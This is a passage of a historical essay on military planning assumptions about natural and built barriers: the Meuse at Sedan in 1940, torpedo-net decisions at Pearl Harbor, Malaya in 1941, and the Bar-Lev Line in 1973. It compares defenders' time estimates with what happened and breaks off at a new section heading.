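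The main crossing point was the northern tip of a bend in the river, beside the village of Gaulier. French maps showed bunkers with overlapping fire along the whole river, but the French had left a gap of 1.5 kilometres here. It was also the easiest place to approach, because villages hid the road down to the river and German engineers could store their boats and bridge parts at a large textile factory on the bank. The French had less excuse for this gap than for most of their mistakes, since a German army had bridged the river at almost the same spot in August 1914.

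At 16:00 infantry and engineers paddled across in rubber boats. Lieutenant Colonel Hermann Balck, who commanded the leading regiment, had rehearsed the crossing on the Moselle until every man could handle a boat as well as an engineer. Once across, his troops moved inland and attacked the bunkers from the flank and rear. By about midnight the engineers had finished a bridge that could carry tanks, which crossed in the early hours of 14 May.

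The river meadows behind the gap were well suited to mines, but there were hardly any. The Second Army had 16,000 mines for a front of about 70 kilometres. It set aside 7,000 for the cavalry in the Ardennes and 7,000 for the blockhouses on the border, which left 2,000 for the Meuse. Weapons and Warfare compares this with the half a million mines that German and Italian forces laid on a front of similar length at El Alamein in 1942. Armies learned to use mines on that scale only later in the war, but the French also failed to use the few they had. The 55th Division received 422, and before the attack the French dug up most of those they had laid, because the damp soil meant that they needed greasing again.

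The men of the 55th Division were mostly reservists over thirty who had spent eight months pouring concrete. In the winter, a lieutenant received fifteen days' arrest for ordering anti-tank gun practice in a quarry. Companies rotated between building work, farm work and the front, and often came back to positions they did not know. By May, one battalion commander had three companies, each from a different regiment. Frieser concludes that the army's mistake was to build too many bunkers, since the work left no time to train the men inside them.

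The French thought they had more time before a German attack, as the timing of one order shows. On 10 May, the day of the invasion, the corps commander decided to insert another division, the 71st, into the line beside the 55th. The 55th was to complete its move on the night of 13 May. He would hardly have chosen that night if he had expected an assault on the fourth day. The Germans attacked when the exchange was half finished.

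### Where the river held

The Germans had far more trouble crossing the Meuse at other places that day. West of Gaulier, at Donchery, one of Guderian's divisions had to cross open meadows under fire from bunkers and artillery. It gained a firm footing only in the evening, after troops from the Gaulier crossing had taken some of those bunkers from behind. On the other flank, another division lost 81 of its 96 rubber boats to French fire. It got across largely because a sergeant with about a dozen men broke through the bunkers on the far bank.

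At Monthermé, north-west of Sedan, General Georg-Hans Reinhardt's tank corps reached the Meuse where it runs through a deep, wooded valley. Regular colonial troops held the far side. Reinhardt's infantry crossed on 13 May, but the defenders kept them in a small bridgehead until the morning of 15 May. The line gave way largely because of breakthroughs on either side. According to another Weapons and Warfare article, these alarmed General André Corap of the French Ninth Army, who ordered his men to abandon the river while Reinhardt's corps was still on the German side.

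The comparison between these places is better evidence than most for the engineers' rule about covering fire, because the river, the attacking army and the day were the same. It is still imperfect, because the Germans attacked most heavily at Gaulier, with most of their guns, and the valley at Monthermé is much steeper. A few more bunkers at the bend might have delayed Balck's regiment without stopping it.

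Clausewitz compared a river defence to a brittle tool, which either withstands a blow or breaks completely, and the Meuse fit that description. The French held the Germans at Monthermé for two days, but this gained them nothing once the Germans had crossed the river at Gaulier.

### The late counter-attack

The French had prepared for a breakthrough, which is further evidence that they did not think the barrier absolute. Jacobsen and colleagues reject the common charge that France scattered all its tanks along the front. The army had formed armoured reserve divisions with heavy, well-protected tanks, and it expected to use them against an enemy who had broken through and outrun his supplies.

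For about eight hours, between the first boat crossings and the completion of the bridge, a counterattack would have met German infantry without tanks. The corps at Sedan had two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks in reserve for this purpose, but they did not attack until the morning of 14 May, some sixteen hours after the first boats crossed. On the evening of 13 May, a false report of German tanks at the village of Bulson had caused gunners and headquarters staff to flee, blocking the roads. General Lafontaine of the 55th Division then lost much of the night seeking confirmation of his orders. German tanks reached the ridge at Bulson shortly before his troops did and drove them back.

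In Clausewitz's river example, the defenders had to arrive within half the bridging time. At Sedan the Germans needed eight hours and the French took sixteen:

reserve's arrival ÷ bridging time = 16 ÷ 8 = 2

Even if the Germans had taken twice as long over their bridge, the French would only have arrived as they finished it.

Higher commanders were slower still. *dark days of spring* describes how General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the armies in the north-east, told General Aimé Doumenc, "Our front has caved in at Sedan," and sat down with his head in his hands. Doumenc showed him on the map that three armoured divisions were intact and could pinch off the bridgehead. One was close to Sedan on 14 May, but its corps commander called off that day's planned attack and spread its tanks along a defensive line. The French attacked the bridgehead from 15 to 17 May and the fighting was heavy,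 but by then Guderian had turned west. The Allies had also sent bombers against the bridges on 14 May, but they lost many aircraft and failed to destroy the bridges.

### What the three explanations account for

The misjudgement view fits the staff's estimate of two weeks. The army had Prételat's exercise in its own files, so the error is closer to Campbell's, who could have found better figures in a library, than to Comte's. The staff also worked out how long the Germans would need to bring up heavy guns, but the Germans used aircraft instead. The French had a precedent for this, because German dive-bombers had supported the army in Poland the previous September. *Trying Not to Lose It*, an article published by Marine Corps University, adds that an army with a slow doctrine particularly needed a watertight plan, and blames Gamelin and his staff for failing to produce one.

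But this view doesn't easily explain why Halder made nearly the same estimate as the French. It also exaggerates how clear Prételat's warning was at the time. Armies run many exercises, and people remember the one that proved right. To show that the staff should have believed Prételat, a historian would need the results of the other French exercises of the 1930s. If several gave a figure near 60 hours, the staff was negligent, but if only Prételat's did, his colleagues had some reason to treat it as an outlier.

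The French had another excuse, because their estimate of where the Germans would attack was correct for several months, until early 1940. Jacobsen and colleagues explain that the first German plans put the main attack further north, through the Low Countries, as the French expected. Good intelligence from Hitler's opponents in the German army made the French confident that they could read his intentions, and false alarms throughout the winter made the real warnings harder to recognise.

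Limited resources, as well as misjudgement, explain the weak garrison. Jacobsen and colleagues find that available resources mattered most in the war plans of the 1930s, and that threat assessments played a comparatively small part. For much of this period France kept its conscripts for only one year, and it could not put a good division everywhere. Some sector had to receive the 55th, and the belief that the Meuse was a strong barrier made it easier to justify placing the division there.

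The delay view explains more of what happened after 12 May. Even with the staff's poor estimate, the French had enough troops and tanks near Sedan to attack a bridgehead that held only infantry for its first night. The American historian Robert Doughty, in *The Breaking Point* (1990), blames the doctrine of "methodical battle", under which senior commanders controlled each step and units waited for orders and artillery before moving. An army that worked this way could fight well on a prepared timetable but could not reach a crossing in eight hours. Doughty also stresses that German infantry and engineers won the crossing in hard fighting before the tanks arrived, so on his account a faster defence could have attacked them while they had no tanks across the river.

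The two views are hard to separate here because the wrong estimate also slowed the defence. The French rationed shells, reshuffled their divisions and kept their armoured reserves at a distance because they thought they had more time. This can be partly tested, because if bad estimates were the main cause of the delays, the French should have sped up once they knew about the crossing. They did not. Lafontaine lost the night of 13 May after the Germans had crossed, and the armoured division lost the whole of the next day. The misjudgement explains why the reserves started late, but the doctrine better explains why they then moved so slowly.

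Frieser's interpretation lends some support to the selection view. He argues that both sides had solid armies and sound plans, and that the French defeat was not inevitable. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* quotes the preface to his book, which calls it a myth that German leaders planned the campaign as a "Blitzkrieg", a lightning war. If the Germans had no such master plan, French intelligence could not have discovered one. The traffic jams and the destroyed boats also suggest that the plan could easily have failed. If it had, few people would now remember the Ardennes as an example of bad planning.

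The fact that the plan nearly failed does not show that the barrier usually holds. The Germans had crossed this stretch of the Meuse in 1914, which should have lowered anyone's confidence in it. A better comparison is December 1944, when German tanks again drove through the Ardennes towards the Meuse, against a thin American line. Their leading units came within a few miles of the river on the ninth day but did not cross it. American commanders had also misjudged the sector, but they sent reserves to the main road junctions within days and held the most important one, Bastogne. Snow, a shortage of fuel and Allied air power also hampered the Germans, so the different outcome cannot be attributed to the reserves alone. Still, the defenders were wrong in both years about where the attack would come, and they reacted much faster in 1944.

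## Could the planners have known? Shallow harbours and jungle in 1941

Historians cannot easily judge whether French planners should have believed Prételat's exercise. The American navy's estimate of the torpedo threat to Pearl Harbor is easier to judge, because the officers discussed it in letters that investigators later published. In Malaya, which Japan attacked within hours of Pearl Harbor, British officers had predicted the main line of attack four years earlier, but the defence still failed.

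### The letters about torpedo nets

On the night of 11 November 1940, British aircraft torpedoed three Italian battleships at anchor in Taranto, in southern Italy. Eleven days later Stark wrote to Admiral James Richardson, who then commanded the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. According to *Pearl Harbor Attack*, Stark said Taranto had added to his already great concern for the fleet and asked what equipment Washington should provide. Richardson replied on 28 November that torpedo nets inside the harbour were "neither necessary nor practicable", because space was tight and the ships were not within torpedo range of the entrances. His point about the entrances applies to submarines, which have to come in that way, but not to aircraft.

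Richardson rejected nets again in January, in the United States Fleet's *Situation Concerning the Security of the Fleet* (1941). He argued that they would obstruct large ships and seaplanes, and that enemy carriers were unlikely to get close enough to attack. He did not mention the depth of the water, though he later wrote in his memoirs that his staff had considered it. American torpedoes dived too deep to work in the harbour, and the staff had no intelligence that Japanese torpedoes did better. Richardson admitted that it was a mistake to assume Japanese torpedoes had the same limits.

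Other people in Washington took the danger more seriously. On 24 January 1941 the secretary of the navy, Frank Knox, ranked torpedo planes second only to bombers among the threats to Pearl Harbor, and he considered the defences against both unsatisfactory.

Stark's letter of 15 February, the Navy Department's *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (1941), gave a desired depth of 150 feet as well as the 75-foot minimum. Stark added that the British at Taranto had dropped their torpedoes in 14 to 15 fathoms (84 to 90 feet). That depth was consistent with his minimum.

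But the same letter contained a hint that the minimum was wrong. Stark mentioned that the French had surrounded their battleship *Richelieu* with double nets at Dakar, in West Africa, although the water there was "very shallow". He did not discuss why they had used nets. British forces had attacked the ship at Dakar on 8 July 1940, and the government told the House of Lords the next day that she had been lying in shallow water (Hansard, 1940). Time's *At Sea Daring at Dakar* reports that aircraft from the carrier *Hermes* torpedoed her and she settled by the stern. Richardson's memoirs give the charted depth where the aircraft dropped their torpedoes as seven fathoms, or 42 feet. If that figure is right, an aerial torpedo had already worked, seven months before Stark wrote, in water slightly shallower than Pearl Harbor.

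Admiral Husband Kimmel had replaced Richardson by the time Stark's letter arrived. On 12 March Kimmel recommended that the navy supply no nets until it had developed a light one that crews could lay quickly (Kimmel, 1941, *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor*). On 20 March Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the local naval district, replied to a similar letter and also advised against nets, partly because the harbour was only 45 feet deep.

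On 13 June Admiral Royal Ingersoll, writing for Stark, withdrew the 75-foot minimum in the Navy Department's *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks* (1941). He reported that some American and British torpedoes now made much shallower dives and still ran well. An anchored ship was therefore not safe at any depth if the attacker had enough room to approach and the torpedo had enough distance to arm itself. But he added that an attack in 10 fathoms or more was "much more likely".

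| Depth | Fathoms | Feet |
|---|---|---|
| Taranto, as Stark gave it in February | 14–15 | 84–90 |
| Taranto, as Ingersoll gave it in June | 13–15, with several drops perhaps in 11–12 | 78–90, with several drops perhaps in 66–72 |
| Stark's minimum | 12.5 | 75 |
| Ingersoll's "much more likely" depth | 10 | 60 |
| Pearl Harbor | 7.5 | 45 |
| Dakar, July 1940 | 7 | 42 |

According to Ingersoll's revised figures, the British may have dropped torpedoes in less than 75 feet of water in the same raid that Stark had described. Ingersoll's added remark about 10 fathoms (60 feet) was a reasonable guess about what an attacker would prefer, but an officer at Pearl Harbor, where the water was 45 feet deep, could easily have read it as a new minimum.

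Ingersoll sent Kimmel a copy, but the navy did not reconsider nets for Pearl Harbor. A naval court of inquiry concluded in 1944 that the June letter had not changed the view expressed in February, according to *Pearl Harbor Attack*. The navy also rejected barrage balloons, which would have obstructed American aircraft, and smoke, which the strong winds would have blown away.

This decision meets the first condition for a failed barrier assumption, since the navy left out a defence partly because of the depth. The depth's influence is harder to judge because Richardson, Stark and Kimmel also objected to the nets themselves, whose anchors and moorings took up about 200 yards. If all three had known about Dakar, they might still have waited for a lighter net, though probably with more urgency.

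### How Japan made the torpedo work

A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before it rises to its running depth. In the open sea, Japanese torpedoes sank about 150 feet, according to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015). When Japanese crews practised attacking ships in a bay in 1939, their torpedoes stuck in the mud. The National Park Service's *The Pearl Harbor Attack* adds that both navies thought an aerial torpedo attack on Pearl Harbor was impossible. The attacker's experts had shared the defender's doubts, as Halder had about the Ardennes.

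In the summer of 1941 Japanese pilots tried dropping torpedoes while flying very low and slowly, with their wheels and flaps down. Even when dropped from 10 metres, the torpedoes plunged to a depth of about 20 metres (66 feet).

The solution was to stop the torpedo rolling as it fell. Horizontal rudders at the tail could turn its nose upwards as soon as it hit the water, but only if it was the right way up. If it had rolled onto its side, the rudders would turn it off course, and if it was upside down they would drive it deeper. Engineers used a gyroscope to move a small metal fin on each side of the torpedo, which kept it upright as ailerons keep an aeroplane level. The metal fins were too small to work in air, so they covered each one with a wooden fin thirty times as large, which broke off on impact. Many books credit the larger wooden fins at the tail instead, but the museum points out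 that Japan had used those since about 1937.

In trials that began in September, the new torpedoes plunged about 12 metres. By early November the best pilots could usually keep the plunge to 10 metres while flying at 160 knots, 20 metres above the water. This reversed Stark's comparison:

depth a torpedo needs (about 33 feet) < depth of the harbour (45 feet)

The method was barely ready in time. In a final test, two of the three crews succeeded, but the least skilled crew's torpedo stuck in the seabed. Only 50 of the new torpedoes were available when most of the fleet left for its assembly point. The carrier *Akagi* waited for the rest and joined the fleet two days before it sailed for Hawaii.

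Forty torpedo planes attacked on 7 December. Counts of their hits vary, partly because the damage on some ships overlapped, but a common total is 19. *West Virginia* took seven, *Oklahoma* five, and *California* and the old target ship *Utah* two each. *Nevada* and the cruisers *Helena* and *Raleigh* took one each. The naval court found that torpedoes did the most damage to the ships, but the worst loss of life was on *Arizona*, which a bomb destroyed. That ship lost 1,177 of the 2,403 American dead reported in *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Pentagon review of the two commanders' treatment. Torpedo nets might have saved several battleships, but the attack would still have been a disaster.

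The harbour also had few other defences ready. Army radar operators detected the incoming aircraft almost an hour before the attack, but an inexperienced officer assumed they were American bombers. According to Dorn, the army's fighters were on four hours' notice and its anti-aircraft ammunition was some distance from the guns. The ships' gunners opened fire within about five minutes. Unlike a river, shallow water does not slow an attacker who has the right equipment, so it gained the defenders no time.

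The American planners could not have known about the wooden fins in February or June, because Japan had not yet tested them. In this respect their mistake was like Comte's. The naval court classed the new torpedo as a secret weapon and stated that the best professional opinion in the United States and Britain had considered such an attack impracticable.

The attack on Dakar makes the mistake look more like Campbell's, since better information existed and the navy could have asked the British for it. The British used a different method at Taranto, in which a wire held up the torpedo's nose as it fell. American officers may not have known about the wire, but knowing that a shallow drop had worked would have been enough to make them doubt the 75-foot minimum. In the court's defence, its statement was about shallow water combined with a short approach, and the pilots at Dakar may have had more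 room.

### Malaya, where the planners did know

Three days after Pearl Harbor, Japanese bombers used the same type of torpedo in open water to sink the British warships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya. The ships had come to help protect Singapore, Britain's main naval base in the region, which lay on an island at the southern end of the Malay Peninsula. When the British planned the base in the 1920s, they expected an attack from the sea and thought the jungle to the north would protect its landward side.

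Two officers rejected this assumption well before the war. In 1937 Major-General William Dobbie, who commanded the army in Malaya, and Colonel Arthur Percival, his chief staff officer, studied an attack on Singapore from the Japanese point of view. They concluded that Japan would probably land in southern Thailand and northern Malaya, capture the airfields and advance south. They also disagreed with the common belief that the winter monsoon would prevent landings on the east coast. In 1938 Dobbie warned London that an attack from the north was the greatest danger to Singapore, and that infantry could pass through most of the jungle.

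Japan attacked in much this way on 8 December 1941, during the monsoon. Percival, who had written the warning, now commanded the army defending Malaya.

The British had only partly acted on the warning. In 1940 they made the air force the main defence of Malaya and aimed to have 336 modern aircraft there by the end of 1941. They had about 160 when the attack came, many of them obsolete. The army had spread out to protect airfields that had too few aircraft to use them. Percival had no tanks, because Britain had sent its tanks and best fighters to places where it was already fighting, or to the Soviet Union. A plan to occupy the likely landing beaches in Thailand depended on moving first, but the British commander-in-chief hesitated to violate Thai neutrality and did not give the order in time. A line of defences that Dobbie had begun north of Singapore remained unfinished.

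The Japanese seldom had to cross deep jungle. They moved down the main roads with tanks and bicycles, and when they met a defended position they sent infantry round it through plantations and the edge of the forest, or landed troops from boats behind it. Most of the defending battalions had little jungle training and stayed close to the roads, a mistake Clausewitz had criticised in commanders fighting in mountains. But Ian Stewart had trained his battalion, the 2nd Argyll and Sutherland Highlanders, to fight away from the roads, and it did so effectively until Japanese tanks broke through at the Slim River in January 1942.

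In 1939 London had set 180 days as the time that Singapore might have to hold out before a fleet could relieve it. It surrendered on 15 February 1942, 69 days after the first landings:

actual time ÷ planned time = 69 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.38

This ratio measures the whole defence, not just the jungle. Dobbie's estimate of the jungle was sound, but the forces in Malaya were too weak to hold for as long as London expected. The misjudgement view can explain this only if it includes Handel's third stage, in which analysts must persuade leaders to act. Even then, London had a reason for its choice, since Britain was already at war with Germany and Italy, while Japan had not yet attacked. The delay view fits better, because a correct warning did not provide aircraft, tanks or trained troops.

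### Signals, noise and hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gives the best-known explanation of why the attack surprised American officials. She called evidence of the coming attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise". Officials had many signals, she argued, but they also had evidence that pointed to a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union or South-East Asia. Readers can pick out the signals afterwards because they know what happened. The historian David Kahn later objected that American codebreakers never intercepted a message that revealed the plan, so there were fewer useful signals than her account suggests.

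Wohlstetter's explanation accounts better for the failure to predict the date and place of the attack than for the failure to foresee the use of torpedoes. Officers trying to guess where Japan would strike had to sort through a flood of messages, while those considering torpedo nets had a narrow technical question and a few recent raids to study. Ingersoll even sent them the correct answer, although his remark about 10 fathoms weakened its effect.

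In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing an outcome strongly affects people's judgement of how likely it was. Participants read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average. Another group, told that the British had won and asked how likely this had been from the rest of the account, gave an average of about 57 per cent. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had been told the result to answer as if they did not know it, and they still showed the bias.

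In the torpedo case, hindsight could likewise make Dakar seem more obvious than it was in 1941. It is fairer to judge the navy by what officers wrote before the attack. The June letter is strong evidence against the navy, because Ingersoll wrote in it, 177 days before the attack, that no depth was safe. Dakar is weaker evidence because, although British officials had made the raid public, Richardson connected it with Pearl Harbor only in his memoirs.

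Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the worst ones usually come from leaders who do not act on warnings they receive, and less often from the people who collect information. He also thought every remedy has drawbacks. Planners who always prepare for the worst case waste resources, and if they raise the alarm too often, people stop listening. If an official's job is to challenge every estimate, people soon treat the challenges as a formality.

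The nets illustrate Betts's point about the drawbacks of precautions, since they would have obstructed the fleet's only operating base in the area every day to guard against an attack that might never come. Malaya supports his point about leaders. But his argument is less convincing when applied to a physical limit, because the navy could have tested the limit by dropping practice torpedoes in 45 feet of water, whereas no experiment could have shown when Japan would attack.

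### Testing the 75-foot assumption

People who think that planners can test such assumptions beforehand often point to Assumption-Based Planning, the RAND method that Dewar described. Echevarria (1998), in *Tomorrow's Army*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, sets out its five steps. Applied to the 75-foot minimum in February 1941, they might have gone as follows:

1. Planners list what they are assuming, including what they have not stated. Stark had stated the 75-foot minimum. He had not stated that he expected Japanese torpedoes to behave like American and British ones, or that he expected this to remain true for as long as the fleet used the harbour.
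2. They ask which assumptions are vulnerable. The 75-foot minimum was, because engineers could alter a torpedo and the depths at Taranto were already close to that figure.
3. They choose signposts to warn them of trouble. A successful drop anywhere in less than 75 feet of water would have been a good one. Japanese trials would have been better evidence but were hard to watch, since the American naval attaché in Tokyo had to notify the Japanese navy before leaving the city.
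4. They look for shaping actions to help the assumption hold. The navy could not stop Japanese engineers, but a torpedo also needed about 200 yards of clear water to arm itself. Barges moored beside the battleships might have blocked some approaches, at the cost of more congestion.
5. They prepare hedging actions in case the assumption fails anyway. The navy could have set a deadline for a light net, or placed heavy nets around the most exposed berths in the meantime.

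Stark and Kimmel came close to the last step. Both wanted a light net, but Stark wrote only that he hoped the navy could develop one in the near future, and neither man set a date for reconsidering the decision. If they had agreed in February to review it as soon as someone dropped a torpedo successfully in less than 75 feet of water, Ingersoll's letter would have forced a review in June. The navy might not have been able to produce a light net by December, but it would have had nearly six months to try.

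In this example, we know from hindsight which assumption to test. The navy's plans contained many others, and a staff that examined them all would have had little time for anything else. Knox's ranking of torpedo planes as second among the dangers, a few weeks before Stark wrote, weakens this objection. A staff that examined only the assumptions behind the top few dangers would have reached the 75-foot figure quickly.

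Echevarria supports the method but warns that signposts are rarely clear. Before 1914, military theorists assumed that attackers with superior firepower could cross ground swept by modern rifles and machine guns. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 seemed to confirm this, because Japanese troops had made many successful attacks with enough artillery and machine-gun support, but the assumption failed badly on the Western Front. Echevarria also points out that planners can list only the assumptions they are able and willing to recognise. Richardson's staff might never have listed the assumption that Japanese torpedoes were no better than American ones, because it did not occur to them to doubt it.

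### Preparing to recover

Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer and military historian, argued in *On Flexibility* (2011) that armies cannot reliably predict an enemy's new weapons and methods. He thought they should prepare to recover quickly after a surprise, so that they do not have to identify the right assumption in advance. To do this, he argued, they need a doctrine that does not depend on one way of fighting, units and weapons that can serve several purposes, commanders who can improvise, and a fast way to pass lessons from one unit to another.

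Pearl Harbor shows how little time defenders can have to adapt. The Japanese lost five torpedo planes, mostly among the last to attack, as the ships' gunners recovered from their surprise. But the National Park Service estimates that the main battle line was out of action within 15 minutes, too soon for anyone to devise a new defence. The longer recovery went much better, and six of the eight battleships in the harbour eventually returned to service. The shallow water helped, because salvage crews could reach and raise ships that would have been lost in the open sea.

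The defenders of Malaya had weeks to adapt. Stewart's battalion had already shown how to fight away from the roads, but Percival's army had no quick way to teach this to tired, scattered units during a retreat. Most of its battalions were still fighting from the roads when they fell back to Singapore.

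## Did the barrier fail or its defence? The Suez Canal in 1973 and the Gaza fence in 2023

One of Finkel's examples of an army that recovered from a surprise is his own, the Israeli army. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal while Syria attacked Israel in the north. Israel had held the canal's east bank since 1967, when it took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt. Israeli planners had estimated how many hours the canal defences would delay an attack, and historians know roughly when each stage of the crossing took place. We can therefore ask whether the barrier failed or the force behind it did. The same question applies to Israel's fence along the Gaza border, which Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, broke through on 7 October 2023.

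### The canal, the sand wall and the forts

The canal was about 200 metres wide, and its concrete sides rose one to three metres above the water, so a vehicle could not drive straight out. Israeli engineers had heaped sand into a steep wall on the east bank. Most accounts put the wall's height at 20 metres or more, although Country Studies, a US Library of Congress series, gives eight to ten.

In 1968 and 1969 Israel spent about $235 million on a chain of some thirty concrete forts along the wall, seven to ten kilometres apart. This was the Bar-Lev Line, named after Haim Bar-Lev, then the army's chief of staff. A road about ten kilometres behind the canal served the artillery and the nearest tanks, and commanders could gather reserves along a second road thirty kilometres back.

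Israeli engineers also laid pipes to pump oil onto the canal and set it alight. According to O'Ballance's *No Victor, No Vanquished*, the patches of oil would have burned for 30 to 40 minutes at around 700 degrees. Egyptian frogmen blocked the pipes the night before the attack, and the Israelis did not notice. The Egyptians claimed that many of the taps would not have worked anyway, because nervous garrisons had closed them too tightly to turn by hand.

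Israeli planners calculated that the Egyptians would need at least 24 hours, and perhaps 48, to break through the sand wall and establish a sizeable bridgehead. The National's *Baki Zaki Youssef*, an obituary of an Egyptian engineer, gives the Israeli estimate as 12 hours to two days. On either estimate, the wall was meant to delay an attack and gain time for Israel to mobilise. Israel normally had about 75,000 regulars and conscripts in uniform, by O'Ballance's count, and needed up to 72 hours to reach its full strength of about 310,000.

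### Stop line or trip-wire

Israeli generals disagreed about what the forts were for. According to *Bar Lev Line*, an account by the website GlobalSecurity, the planners intended each fort to hold 15 men, who would watch the Egyptians and act partly as a trip-wire while tanks waited further back to counter-attack. Generals Ariel Sharon and Israel Tal opposed the line from the start because they thought fixed posts would only give the Egyptians permanent targets. David Elazar, who was chief of staff by 1973, preferred fortifications to mobile defence.

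As the Israeli activist Uri Avnery remembers it in *The Bar-Lev line*, the government never decided to build the line. He says the army put up a single fort, came under fire from both sides of it, and added more until they ran the length of the canal. Bronfeld's *Defense*, a study published by the Israeli army, instead presents the forts as a deliberate choice by military leaders to invest heavily in defence. The line cost so much that it is hard to believe nobody approved it, but Avnery's version would help to explain why its purpose stayed unclear.

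By 1973 the army had closed some of the forts, leaving about 22. Yet its plan for defending the canal with regular troops, code-named Dovecote, treated the forts as a "stop line" that Israel had to hold at all costs. The plan assigned only about 800 infantry to the forts. It relied mainly on about 300 tanks to stop an attack, and the nearest were supposed to drive up to firing positions on the sand wall as soon as one began.

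This confusion about the forts' purpose did serious harm once the war started. Garrisons meant to give warning should have left after giving it, and garrisons meant to stop the Egyptians needed far more men. Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Sinai, did not order a general evacuation until about twenty hours into the war, when Egyptian troops had surrounded nearly every fort. Until then, Egyptian infantry ambushed the tank crews who kept driving towards the canal to help the men inside. These rescue attempts account for much of Israel's heavy loss of tanks in the first two days.

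### Water pumps instead of explosives

Egyptian engineers had to open seventy gaps in the sand wall, each seven metres wide. Each gap required moving 1,500 cubic metres of sand. Sixty men with a bulldozer and 600 pounds of explosives needed five or six hours to open one if nobody fired at them. The bulldozer first had to cross the canal under Israeli artillery fire.

Baki Zaki Youssef, the engineer in the obituary, had worked on the Aswan High Dam in the early 1960s, where builders used jets of water to move huge amounts of sand. The National reports that at a meeting of senior officers in 1969 he suggested doing the same to the Israeli wall. Another account dates the suggestion to the end of 1971 and credits an unnamed young officer. Both could be true if the army did not take up the idea straight away.

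The army bought 300 British pumps and found that five of them could open a gap in three hours. In 1972 it added 150 more powerful German pumps, and two of these with three British ones cut the time to two hours:

time per gap with pumps ÷ time with explosives ≈ 2 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 0.36

This was a case of substitution, but it was less secret than the wooden fins on Japan's torpedoes. Egyptian engineers used the water cannon in training exercises, and the Israelis apparently did not realise that this undermined the estimate. As with the American navy and Dakar, there was evidence against the estimate before the attack.

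### Infantry, gaps and tanks

The Egyptian bombardment began at 14:05 on 6 October. People who say the line fell in two or three hours are describing only one stage of what followed.

| Stage of the crossing | Time after the attack began |
|---|---|
| First infantry on the east bank | 25 minutes |
| Many of the gaps in the sand wall open | 2 to 3 hours |
| Bridges and ferries ready in the northern sector | Within 9 hours |
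| First tanks across the bridges | About 10 hours |
| Bridges and ferries ready in the southern sector | More than 16 hours |

The first soldiers paddled across in rubber boats and climbed the wall, so neither the water nor the sand delayed them for long. Tanks had to wait for the gaps and then for bridges or ferries. In the south, the wall contained clay that resisted the pumps. The pumped water also left mud a metre deep in some gaps, and engineers had to cover it with wood, stone or steel before vehicles could pass.

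The National compares the Israeli estimate with the time it took to break through the wall, which was under three hours. But the planners were estimating how long it would take to establish a sizeable bridgehead, and a gap without a bridge lets no tanks through. By dawn on 7 October, about 16 hours after the attack began, Egypt had some 50,000 troops and 400 tanks on the east bank. (Country Studies puts 80,000 troops across by midnight, which is hard to reconcile with the lower count at dawn.) Taking dawn as the time when the bridgehead became sizeable:

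against the 24-hour estimate: 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.67

against the 48-hour estimate: 16 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.33

The barrier therefore fell short of the estimate, but by much less than the usual comparison suggests. Using three hours would give ratios of about 0.13 and 0.06. On the fairer figures, this is one of the middle cases that the definition of failure does not clearly settle.

Egypt's planners overestimated the barrier more than Israel's did. O'Ballance reports that they expected 30,000 casualties in the assault, including 10,000 dead, and Soviet officers had predicted as many as 35,000 casualties in four days. By the morning of 7 October, Egypt had lost 280 men killed, 15 aircraft and 20 tanks. Its losses grew later, and the two armies that crossed had about 8,000 dead over the whole war, according to Country Studies. The attackers in the Ardennes and at Pearl Harbor had also taken the obstacle at least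 as seriously as the defenders.

### The defenders on the day

About 450 reservists (436 according to the military writer Blumberg) were in the forts when the attack came. Blumberg describes them as inexperienced and says that 16 forts were fully garrisoned and two partially. The Israelis had 44 guns near the canal. According to The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment*, analysts studying aerial photographs just before the war had counted about 100,000 Egyptian troops, 1,350 tanks and 2,000 guns on the other side. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, said, "You can get a stroke just from the numbers."

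Israel had not called up its reserves because military intelligence had promised about 48 hours' warning of any attack. Intelligence officers did not expect one soon, because they believed that Egypt would not start a major war until its air force could challenge Israel's. O'Ballance reports that the General Staff did not think Egypt could attack before the end of 1975. There had also been a false alarm in May 1973, when the government mobilised some reservists at great expense, against the advice of military intelligence, and no attack came.

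Egypt had found a way to go to war without a stronger air force. It placed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles close to the canal and planned to advance only 12 to 15 kilometres, so that the missiles could protect its troops. The Israelis were right that the Egyptian air force was weak, but they assumed that Egypt had to strengthen it before going to war.

Israel's leaders received a definite warning at about 04:30 on 6 October, nine and a half hours before the attack instead of 48. The warning wrongly put the attack at 18:00, so General Shmuel Gonen, the head of Southern Command, ordered his tank crews to begin taking up their positions at 16:00. By then the Egyptians were already climbing the sand wall.

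The nearest Israeli tanks still reacted much faster than the French reserves had at Sedan. But the Egyptians had planned for tanks to arrive within 15 to 30 minutes, and the first infantry over the wall carried portable anti-tank missiles. They went past the forts and lay in wait about a kilometre inland. Israeli commanders sent tanks forward with hardly any infantry or artillery to fight the missile teams. By midday on 7 October the division defending the Sinai had about 100 of its 291 tanks left. On the delay view, what matters is how soon a reserve arrives, but many tanks reached the canal quickly and the Egyptians destroyed them.

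The first units of two reserve divisions reached the front around noon on 7 October, 22 hours after the attack began. If the canal had held for the estimated 24 hours, they would have arrived two hours before Egypt had a sizeable bridgehead. Instead they arrived about six hours after Egypt had one. Israel's short warning made the problem worse, but the mistaken estimate mattered too. On 8 October one of these divisions attacked the Egyptian positions without enough infantry or artillery, and its strength fell from 183 tanks to about 100.

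### Israel's crossing on 15 and 16 October

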